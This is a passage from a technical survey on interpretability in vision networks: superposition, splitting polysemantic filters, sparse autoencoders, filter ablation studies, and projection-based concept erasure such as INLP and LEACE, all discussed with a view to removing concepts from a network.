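To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored values by that feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the stored values are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are present, the readings are 0.5 for A and B and 0 for C. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, such as a cauliflower and a digital clock.

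It also makes it harder to remove one feature without affecting the others. Setting the first value to zero removes A completely, but it also lowers the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. This side effect would not occur if the directions were perpendicular.

A filter that responds to unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and superposition is only one possible cause. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer could have perpendicular concept directions that don't line up with its axes. Bau and colleagues' rotation creates this situation on purpose, since it mixes the filters without adding any concepts. The cause matters for unlearning because, when the directions are perpendicular, an engineer who finds the right rotation can remove one concept without affecting the rest. In superposition, the layer stores more concepts than it has filters, so no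 rotation gives each concept its own axis.

Elhage and colleagues show that superposition can arise in networks small enough to understand fully. Their result does not establish how much superposition a trained vision network contains, and we cannot determine that by counting polysemantic filters.

### Splitting a filter that has several meanings

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, filter 1660 of the penultimate layer responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for splitting such filters based on where their activation comes from.

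They first look for filters that matter for at least two classes. A filter like this may still have a single meaning, such as fur for two breeds of dog, so for each class they calculate how much every filter in the previous layer contributes on average. They then compare the two lists by cosine similarity and treat a value below 0.5 as a sign of two meanings. For clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47.

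The method then makes three copies of the filter. The first drops the incoming connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second drops those that matter mainly for clocks. Both keep the remaining connections, so the third copy has only those and the network subtracts it. Adding the first two copies and subtracting the third gives the original activation, so the network's output does not change.

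Hesse and colleagues applied this to all the filters in the layer that met their criterion and tested the copies on new images. On images of its own class, the first copy averaged 114% of the original activation and the second 125%. On images of the other class, the averages were −9% and −21%. The split worked well for the two classes that defined it, but the method needs class labels, handles two meanings at a time and provides little information about a filter's response to the other 998 classes. They describe it as a proof of concept.

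*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It collects the image positions that most activate a unit, calculates what each unit in the previous layer contributes at each position, and groups positions with similar contributions. A clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups. Each group becomes a subunit and receives the incoming weights that matter most to it, while the subunits share the weights that no group clearly dominates. The subunits again add up exactly to the original unit.

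The main test used DINOv2, a vision transformer, and compared the original neurons with DUNE and with several ways of finding new directions. Most of these produced eight times as many units as there were neurons. The first score in the table measures how similar the image patches that most strongly activate a unit are to each other in the network's own representation. The second measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on all the test images. Accuracy is the classification accuracy after replacing the original activations with each method's reconstruction.

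| Units | Similarity of strongest patches | Prediction from one concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
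| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

On both measures, the best methods did much better than single neurons, so neurons are not the clearest units in this network. New directions are not automatically clearer, though, because two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored well below the neurons on the first measure.

Splitting separates concepts that share a filter, but it doesn't address the other half of the problem Fong and Vedaldi identified, which is that one concept can be spread over several filters. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits from different neurons may encode the same concept. An engineer who wanted to remove "cauliflower" would have to find every subunit that encodes it.

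### Sparse autoencoders as another way to locate concepts

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions across the whole layer. It converts the activations e into a longer list of values z, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the activations as

ê = b + Σ_k z_k · d_k,

where d_k is the direction of dictionary feature k and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and either penalises active features or limits their number. In a convolutional network, each direction d_k has one entry per filter, like a Net2Vec concept vector, but a sparse autoencoder finds its directions without labels and leaves the naming for later. It could therefore find concepts that are missing from Broden.

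Sparse autoencoders suit the superposition hypothesis because they can have more features than the layer has filters. Researchers have applied them to the convolutional network InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes examples of superposition across layers. A concept stored across layers would be a problem for both Network Dissection and Net2Vec, which examine one layer at a time.

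Most of the recent measurements come from transformers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP's neurons with dictionary features using a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another. Larger dictionaries and stricter limits on how many features can be active at once produced more high-scoring features.

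A high score of this kind doesn't show that a feature matches a concept people would name. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested this with human labels, using sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2. The labels covered bird traits, such as belly pattern, and everyday objects. For each concept, they looked for the single dictionary feature whose active images best matched the labelled ones. They also built groups of up to three features, each time adding the one that best matched the images not yet covered.

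Groups of features consistently did better than single features. One reason is that a sparse autoencoder may split a concept such as "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and another for bellies. The dispute over whether single filters or combinations of them represent concepts therefore applies to dictionary features too. On the bird labels, all the sparse autoencoders also did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the original activations with the concept's labels, which is essentially Net2Vec's classification method. The network's activations contained information about the concepts that small groups of dictionary features did not capture.

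Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. With larger dictionaries, some sparse autoencoders matched the labels better but responded less reliably to these edits. A feature can match "striped belly" in photographs by responding to something that usually accompanies it, such as the bird's habitat, and a larger dictionary has more features that could match by such a coincidence.

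Klotz and colleagues found that the average monosemanticity score hardly differed between trained sparse autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary contains real concepts. The score was designed for single features, so this result does not refute every gain measured with it.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several such measures on 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, vision network and dataset. For one measure, which was new to vision, a language model uses captions of image patches to propose a description of what a feature responds to, then predicts the feature's activation on other patches from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The autoencoders reconstructed the networks' activations well in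 all 27 combinations, explaining 89% to 99% of the variation, but the average prediction score ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. The prediction score was not strongly correlated with the monosemanticity score or any of the other measures.

Some of the scores may be low because the captions omit the detail to which a feature responds. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores for individual images correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features, and the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

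Chiaburu and colleagues also cite several studies that found dictionary features unstable. Bağcı and colleagues measured this by training each sparse autoencoder three times on the same data with different starting weights. Even the Archetypal version, which was designed to be stable, had an average similarity of 86.9% between runs, compared with 91.7% for DUNE. If retraining the sparse autoencoder changes the feature an engineer is targeting, it is hard to argue that the feature is the network's own unit of representation. Hesse and colleagues add that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original network, so its reconstruction could leave out part of the concept to be removed.

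### A comparison that would settle the matter

Each of these studies compares only some of the candidates. Bau and colleagues compared filters with random mixtures, while Fong and Vedaldi compared them with learned vectors. Klotz and colleagues compared dictionary features with learned classifiers but did not score the original neurons. Bağcı and colleagues included the neurons but no vectors learned from labels. The networks, concepts and scores also differ, so the results cannot be combined into one ranking.

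A decisive experiment would score filters, random mixtures, learned vectors and dictionary features on the same layer of the same network, using the same labelled concepts. Researchers would choose the best filter or feature and its threshold on training images, then measure the match on held-out images. They would also need to vary how many filters or features each method may combine, because a single filter is unlikely to match a concept as well as a vector with 256 weights. Scoring an untrained dictionary of the same size would show how much of a match comes from having thousands of features to choose from.

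If single filters did about as well as learned vectors on a concept, the single-filter view would hold for that concept. If single dictionary features came close to the learned vectors while single filters did worse, the concept would have its own direction, distinct from the filter axes. Superposition would then be a likely explanation if the layer held more such directions than filters. If only learned vectors did well, the layer would contain the information, but there would be little evidence that the network stores the concept as a separate unit. The answer could well vary by concept, as the number of filters needed did in Agrawal and colleagues' test.

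## Does switching off the matched filters remove the concept?

IoU scores and learned concept vectors measure correlation, so they can't show whether a filter affects the network's output. Ablation tests for this effect by setting chosen filters to zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged and measuring what the network can no longer do. Ablation is also the simplest edit an engineer could make with a list of labelled filters, so it gives a first idea of how useful the labels are for unlearning.

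### Removing the filters behind one scene class

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran this test on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. They used a revised version of Network Dissection to label the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. This version takes its masks from a segmentation model and counts the top 1% of activations as strong.

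To find the filters that matter for a class, the researchers switched off one filter at a time and measured how much worse the network became at telling that class from all the others. They ranked the filters separately for each class, using training images. They then removed groups of filters, without retraining, and measured accuracy on separate validation images. The four filters that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

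| Filters switched off | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives equal weight to ski resorts and to all other scenes, so guessing scores 50%. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognised about 63% of the ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognised about 7%. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

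The small fall in overall accuracy, from 53.3% to 52.6%, is an average over 365 classes. On the same assumption as before, ski resorts lost about 56 points, which lowers the average by only 0.15 points. The remaining 0.55 points or so came from other classes, which together lost more than three times as much accuracy as ski resorts did. The average doesn't show whether that loss was spread thinly or fell on a few similar scenes, such as other snowy landscapes, which is an important difference for someone trying to limit collateral damage.

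Bau and colleagues also found signs that the network relies on these filters when they attacked it with altered images. They changed a picture of a ski resort too slightly for people to see, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Over 1,000 attacked images, the filters that changed most were those that had ranked as important in the ablations for the original class and the false one.

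These results are good evidence that a class depends on a small share of the filters. They are weaker evidence that Network Dissection's labels would find those filters, because the filters were ranked by the damage caused by switching each one off, not by IoU. The two measures are related, since filters that ranked in the top four for many classes tended to match a concept more closely. This complicates unlearning, because the filters with the clearest labels are often shared by many classes.

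### The dispute over selective filters

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned the importance of clearly selective filters. They measured a unit's selectivity for the class that activates it most, using the formula that Gale and colleagues later criticised under the name CCMAS. A unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

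Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, this rise had almost no correlation with the unit's selectivity (0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so switching off more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective filters were no more important than the others. They concluded that methods for understanding networks through highly selective units may be misleading.

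They also acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes rather than features. A filter that detects snow in images of ski resorts, glaciers and ice rinks would have modest class selectivity even if it responded to all snow and nothing else. Their result therefore does not directly test the labels that Network Dissection assigns.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging the damage over all classes hides what a filter does. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, they switched off a conv5 filter that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 filters, removal lowered accuracy on at least one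 class by more than 10 points, although removing any single filter lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective filters did less damage to overall accuracy. But for the class that suffered most from each removal, removing more selective filters did more damage. A filter's highest IoU with any concept also predicted this damage, though less strongly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that filters aligned with concepts spread their contribution over many classes.

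The worst-hit of 365 classes could lose accuracy by chance alone. The validation set had 200 pictures per class, so a 10-point loss amounts to 20 pictures. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the earlier rotation test, and removed one rotated axis at a time. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than it did when they removed real filters. The rotation test had shown only that filters match concepts better than random mixtures do. This comparison strengthens the case for single filters by showing that the network's answers also depend on them more.

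Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the labels predict which class is hurt most by switching off a filter. They trained a classifier on the IoU scores of filters from three copies of AlexNet and applied it to two other copies. It was correct for 38.67% of the filters, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. The labels therefore carry information about a filter's role, but an engineer who relied on them would still misidentify the most affected class for most filters.

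Removing several filters lowered accuracy on a class much more than removing one. In another experiment, filters were removed one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five filters lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random filters made hardly any difference. This fits the view that combinations of filters represent a concept better than the view that each concept has its own filter, even though each filter has a noticeable effect.

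Training also affects how concentrated the damage is. When Zhou and colleagues added 50% dropout to conv5, no single filter mattered much to any class. Network Dissection also found far fewer interpretable filters in that layer. In conv4, which had no dropout, single filters became more important. Batch normalisation reduced the class-specific damage too. Removing a few filters could therefore work on one network and fail on another with the same architecture.

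Later studies support parts of both positions. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter to most classes, some only to particular classes and some to none. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) again found that interpretable units were not critical to generalisation. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing selective units from the early and middle layers does much more harm during the first few passes through the training data than it does later.

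### Training a network to have fewer selective filters

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a filter that it learned to use. It does not show whether the network needed such a filter in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the loss that the network minimises in training:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity).

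A negative α penalizes selective filters, and a positive α rewards them. Selectivity is the measure Morcos and colleagues used, averaged over the filters in each layer and then over the layers.

In a ResNet18 trained on 200 classes of small photographs, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6% without the extra term. A moderate penalty on selectivity reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. The network got worse only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around two points of accuracy. Even the smallest reward for selectivity that was tested did harm, and the largest reduced the ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

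A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single filters to mixtures of filters. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. On average, even these directions became less selective as the penalty increased, which suggests that the network had reduced its selectivity rather than just moving it. But in the last two convolutional layers, the selectivity of these directions stayed about the same at every penalty strength. Network Dissection finds most object detectors in the late layers, so selectivity may still be hidden in the layers that matter most here.

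The experiment does not contradict the finding that a trained AlexNet loses "youth hostel" when its bed filter is switched off. A network can depend on a selective filter even if it could have learned the task without one. The penalty also applies only to class selectivity, so the networks trained with it may still have had filters for concepts that many classes share, such as wheels or fur.

### Removing objects from generated images

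It is easier to see what a network has lost when it generates images than when it classifies them, because a researcher can look for the missing object in the picture instead of inferring the loss from a label. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn a list of random numbers into an image by training against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generators in the study produced scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms.

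They measured a set of filters' effect on a concept by making two versions of each picture, one with the filters forced on and one with them set to zero. A segmentation model then marked the concept's pixels in both. The average causal effect of a set of filters U on concept c is

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where s_c marks the pixels with the concept and E is the average over images and positions. To compare rare and common concepts, they divided by the share of pixels that the concept usually covers. Suppose that trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 30% with the filters on and 5% with them off. The effect is then (0.30 − 0.05)/0.20 = 1.25. "On" means the filters' average activation where the concept is present.

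Bau and colleagues wanted to find the set of 20 filters, out of 512, with the largest effect, but there are more than 10³⁵ such sets, far too many to try. They instead gave every filter a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. They started from the filters' IoU scores, adjusted the numbers by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, and added a penalty that favours small numbers. They then selected the 20 filters with the highest numbers.

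The results varied by object and by scene. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 filters matched to people, curtains or windows removed most of that object. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but seldom disappeared. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, a similar-looking object such as a painting replaced a window.

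Bau and colleagues suggest that an object resists removal when the generator has learned it as a required part of the scene. A conference room needs chairs, and nearly every bedroom has a window. Some objects may also be harder to remove simply because more filters match them. In one layer of a generator for living rooms, 65 of the 512 filters matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave at least 45. Both explanations could be true, since a generator may well use more filters for objects that it always has to draw.

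The 2020 study of VGG-16 also tested filters chosen by IoU alone, which is the closest to what an engineer with Network Dissection's labels would do. Bau and colleagues took a generator of church pictures and switched off the 20 filters that best matched trees. Over 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while the pictures remained about as realistic and the buildings did not change. The filters matched to trees therefore do help to draw them, but switching those filters off left nearly half of the tree pixels.

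Removal is often incomplete, perhaps because other filters can also produce the concept. In a generator of kitchen images, the peak activation of one window filter predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window, but the generator also drew windows in pictures where that filter was not active at all.

Switching filters off can also improve a generator. Bau and colleagues identified by eye 20 filters that were active on visible flaws in the pictures and set them to zero. This reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random filters left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time. Here, ablation removed something unwanted with little collateral damage, perhaps because nothing in a good picture depends on those flaws.

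### What ablation can miss

A filter may seem unimportant because another one does the same job. Suppose a network recognises a dog when two filters' activations add up to at least 5, and a typical dog gives each of them an activation of 8. Switching off either filter leaves 8, so the network still recognises the dog. Switching off both leaves 0, so it no longer does. A researcher who tested the filters one at a time would rank both as useless. The ski resort experiment, which ranked filters by the damage from removing each one individually, could have missed such pairs. So could a search that removes, at each step, the filter whose loss does the most damage.

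Leavitt and Morcos suggest that redundancy may explain the conflicting results on selectivity. They report that in 2018 Amjad and colleagues confirmed the weak link between selectivity and damage for single units but, when they removed many units in succession, found signs that selective units are beneficial. If removing a single filter does no harm, that therefore doesn't show that the filter has nothing to do with the concept.

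Ablation can also exaggerate a filter's importance. The value that replaces the filter's activation may be unlike anything later layers received in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. In transformer language models, all components add their outputs to a shared set of values. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that setting even an irrelevant component's output to zero can therefore disturb later components, and that replacing the output with its average disturbs them less.

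In contrast, Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting filters to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that these networks replace negative values with zero, so a filter for something uncommon outputs zero most of the time. Its average is a small positive value, so setting the filter to that average would send the next layer a weak signal of the concept for every picture.

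*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that harms the network least, found in practice by gradient descent. Fitted constants did much less measured damage than zero or the average. An experiment that uses zero may therefore overstate how much information a filter carried. If an engineer judges a removal by the accuracy lost, an unsuitable constant can make it look more thorough than it was.

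Removing filters may reduce accuracy on a class without removing the concept the engineer wanted to remove. After losing 20 filters, VGG-16 could hardly recognise ski resorts, but "ski resort" is one of its output classes, while snow is one of the concepts it uses to recognise them. The other 492 filters in the layer may still distinguish snow from sand, and the twelve convolutional layers before it are unchanged. Bau and colleagues did not test whether the network could still detect snow. They do mention studies of network compression in which retraining restored overall accuracy after many filters were removed, so a class that seems lost may also be recoverable.

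The church pictures show that a network can represent something absent from its output. When the tree filters were switched off, the generator drew the walls and windows that the trees had covered. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed more detail than it needed for the original picture.

Later layers can also suppress a concept that an earlier layer contains. When Bau and colleagues forced 20 door filters on at a chosen spot, a door that suited the building's style appeared if the spot was on a building. No door appeared if the spot was in the sky or on a tree. They traced the signal through the later layers and found that it had a weaker effect in those places. Examining only the finished picture would therefore miss the door signal they had added.

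## Turning a location into a removal: masks, projections and weight edits

How an engineer removes a concept depends on where they think the network represents it. If single filters represent concepts, the engineer can switch off the filters labelled "dog". If combinations of filters do, the engineer would instead remove the concept's direction from the layer's activations and leave every filter running. An engineer who trusts neither the filter labels nor the direction can still use them as hints about which weights to retrain.

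### Three operations

Masking sets the activations of the chosen filters to zero, as in the ablation experiments. To make the change permanent, an engineer sets each filter's weights and constant to zero, so the filter outputs zero for every image.

Projection changes all the filters that have a weight in the concept vector. Let f be the list of a layer's activations at one position, and let u be the concept vector scaled to length 1. The product u · f measures how far the activations point in the concept's direction, and

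f′ = f − (u · f) u

takes that part out. Reading the result along u gives u · f − (u · f)(u · u) = 0. The formula applies separately at every position. Masking one filter is the special case in which u has a 1 for that filter and zeros elsewhere.

Projection can produce negative activations, which the later layers never received in training. A gentler version sets the component along u to its average over images without the concept. If the next layer multiplies the activations directly by a weight matrix W, the engineer can build the projection into the weights by replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.

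Retraining uses the location only to decide which weights may change. The engineer freezes the rest of the network and trains the chosen weights to stop using the concept while keeping other abilities. The location can be as coarse as a list of layers. *QR-Erase* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) also selects layers in language and speech models, but subtracts a computed change from their weights instead of retraining them. It measures how training on the unwanted task changes each layer's weights, discards the directions of change shared with tasks to be kept, and subtracts the rest only in layers where the change was larger than average. In one test, editing only the selected layers reduced arithmetic accuracy from 99.5% to 20.3%, while editing every layer reduced it only to 81.3%.

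### Forecasting the damage to other concepts

Network Dissection and Net2Vec both provide information that an engineer can use to estimate collateral damage before changing anything.

The simplest way to forecast the side effects of masking a filter is to count the other concepts for which it is the best match. Fong and Vedaldi's figures imply that the average conv5 filter is the best match for 2.7 concepts in segmentation and 4.6 in classification. The forecast improves if it also includes the filter's share of the total absolute weight in each concept vector. The numbers in this table are invented.

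| Filter | Best match for | Share of "dog" | Share of "cat" | Share of "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog, cat, horse | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| B | dog | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| C | no concept | 15% | 14% | 12% |

The count correctly marks filter A as a poor choice to switch off, but it makes filter C look harmless. The shares show that C contributes to all three concepts. Filter B is the best target because masking it removes 20% of the weight for "dog" and only 4% of the weight for "cat".

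For projection, the forecast comes from the cosine between concept vectors. Suppose v is the vector for "cat", also scaled to length 1. After an engineer removes the direction u for "dog", the reading for "cat" becomes

v · f′ = v · f − (u · v)(u · f) = (v − (u · v) u) · f.

This is the same as taking the dot product of the original activations with a shorter vector. Its squared length is 1 − (u · v)², so a cosine of 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" gives 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. The last column gives this squared length for several pairs of Net2Vec's segmentation vectors.

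| Removed concept | Neighbour | Cosine | Neighbour's squared length left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat | 0.81 | 34% |
| Dog | horse | 0.73 | 47% |
| House | building | 0.77 | 41% |
| Wheel | bicycle | 0.86 | 26% |
| Wheel | wheelchair | 0.53 | 72% |

These figures indicate a risk but do not predict lost accuracy. They would equal the surviving share of the neighbour's signal only if the filters varied independently and by the same amount. The segmentation vectors also use thresholded activations, while the next layer receives the full values. A network might also still recognise cats using other directions.

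The forecast also depends on how the vectors were learned. In Net2Vec's classification task, "cat" is not among the five nearest neighbours of "dog". The fifth has a cosine of 0.44 with "dog", so the cosine for "cat" is no higher. Removing the "dog" classification vector would therefore probably leave at least 80% of the squared length of the "cat" vector. The segmentation vectors may exaggerate the overlap, because the segmentation task seldom required telling dogs from cats.

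### Why a large weight does not mean that a filter contains the concept

Suppose a layer has two filters, and that their activations, measured as differences from their averages, are

filter 1 = c + n and filter 2 = n.

Here c is the concept and n is independent noise with the same variance. For example, c could be dogs and n the brightness of the picture. Subtracting filter 2 from filter 1 gives exactly c, so the best linear readout has the weights (1, −1). The two filters therefore rank equally by |w|, each with a 50% share in the concept, even though filter 2 contains nothing of c. Filter 2 gets a large weight because it cancels the noise in filter 1.

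Projecting out (1, −1) leaves the concept in both filters. The readout is c, so the projection subtracts c/2 from filter 1 and adds c/2 to filter 2, which leaves n + c/2 in each. Each filter's correlation with the concept is then 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, down from 0.71 for filter 1 but up from zero for filter 2. Zeroing filter 1 removes c completely and keeps n in filter 2. The table shows this for c and n that are always 1 or −1.

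| c | n | Original filters | After projecting out (1, −1) | After zeroing filter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) |

Each row still has a different value after the projection, so a later layer could compute c without error. Zeroing filter 1 makes the rows with c = 1 the same as the rows with c = −1.

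Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two brain-recording channels that both pick up a heartbeat, only one of which also picks up the brain signal of interest. They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights might cut the wrong tissue, and might miss the right tissue because a channel that contains the signal can have a small weight. In another of their examples, the classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice as much weight as the channel that has it. The weights are correct for their purpose, since they raise the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

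Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights w that extract a signal from the pattern a that shows how strongly each channel contains it. For a single signal, one can be calculated from the other:

a = Σw / var(w · x),

where x is the list of channel values, Σ is their covariance matrix and var is the variance of the readout. In the two-filter example, the variances are 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1, so multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The pattern correctly places the whole concept in filter 1. Weights and patterns point the same way for every signal only if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is unlikely for the filters of a trained network.

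Net2Vec's vectors are extraction weights, so the warning applies to them. Network Dissection is closer to measuring a pattern, because it scores each filter separately, and cancelling noise in another filter doesn't raise a filter's score. In the example, filter 2 would overlap with the concept no more than expected by chance. An engineer may therefore do better to find a concept with Net2Vec's combination of filters but choose which filters to mask by their individual scores. These scores still have the problems described earlier, including the strict threshold.

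### When masking fails

The result reverses if both filters contain the concept. Suppose that

filter 1 = c + d and filter 2 = c − d,

where d is another concept, independent of c and equally variable. Zeroing filter 1 leaves c − d in filter 2, which still has a correlation of 0.71 with c. Zeroing both removes c but destroys d as well. The readout for c has the weights (1, 1), and projecting them out leaves (d, −d), which contains all of d and nothing of c.

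Projection succeeds here because the two filters are uncorrelated and equally variable, so the pattern points in the same direction as the weights. In general, projecting out a vector removes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept only if the vector points along the pattern. Masking removes that difference only if the mask covers every filter in the pattern, and it does little other damage only if those filters contain little else. Masking can fail in the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated at random, because the rotation spreads each concept over nearly all of the new axes.

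### Concept vectors based on patterns

Projection can use the pattern instead of the weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose this for concept activation vectors, the vectors used in TCAV. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activations of images with the concept minus the average activations of images without it. Computing it requires no classifier or tuning.

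To compare the accuracy of pattern vectors and classifier weights, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, for example by adding a timestamp to a photograph of skin. The change in activations between the two images gives the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, pattern vectors were closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what they were designed to do. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend using weights to detect a concept, and patterns when the direction itself matters, as it does in removal.

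Part of the error in the classifier weights comes from differences in scale between filters. If a filter's activations become 1,000 times larger, the classifier needs only a tiny weight for it, although the filter contains more of the concept in absolute terms. The filter's entry in the pattern vector instead grows with its activations. Rescaling the filters' activations beforehand improved the classifier weights, but they remained less accurate than the pattern vectors.

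The choice between pattern vectors and classifier weights also affects TCAV's test of whether a network uses a concept. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wings or the beak, so the networks had to use that part. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern vectors gave the strongest possible TCAV scores, while classifier weights understated the dependence. In ResNet18, both gave the strongest score.

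Patterns can also mix correlated concepts. If most pictures of dogs show grass, the average difference between pictures with and without dogs includes the response to grass, so removing that pattern would damage "grass" too. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. However, patterns let an engineer predict collateral damage more exactly. If the patterns for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of s, projecting out the "dog" pattern reduces the squared length of the average difference for "cat" to 1 − s² times its original value.

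### Removing everything that a linear classifier can use

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method, deals with the failure of a single projection by repeating the process. It trains a linear classifier, projects out the classifier's weights, and trains a new classifier on what remains. In the first two-filter example, one round leaves n + c/2 in both filters. The next classifier has the weights (1, 1), and projecting them out leaves nothing, which removes the noise along with the concept.

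Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a formula that needs only one step. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. For a concept that is present or absent, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, it amounts to

r(x) = x − a · (w · (x − μ)) / (w · a), with w = Σ⁻¹a,

where x is the list of activations, μ is its average and a is the pattern. LEACE reads the concept with the weights but subtracts it along the pattern. In the first example, w is (1, −1) and a is (1, 0). The readout is c, and subtracting it from filter 1 alone leaves (n, n). Unlike zeroing filter 1, this keeps the noise in both filters. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the mask, if c and n have a variance of 1.

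Belrose and colleagues prove that if images with and without the concept have the same average activations, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. This is because replacing each image's activations with the average for its class never increases a linear classifier's average loss, and when the averages are equal, the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. Among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest average squared change.

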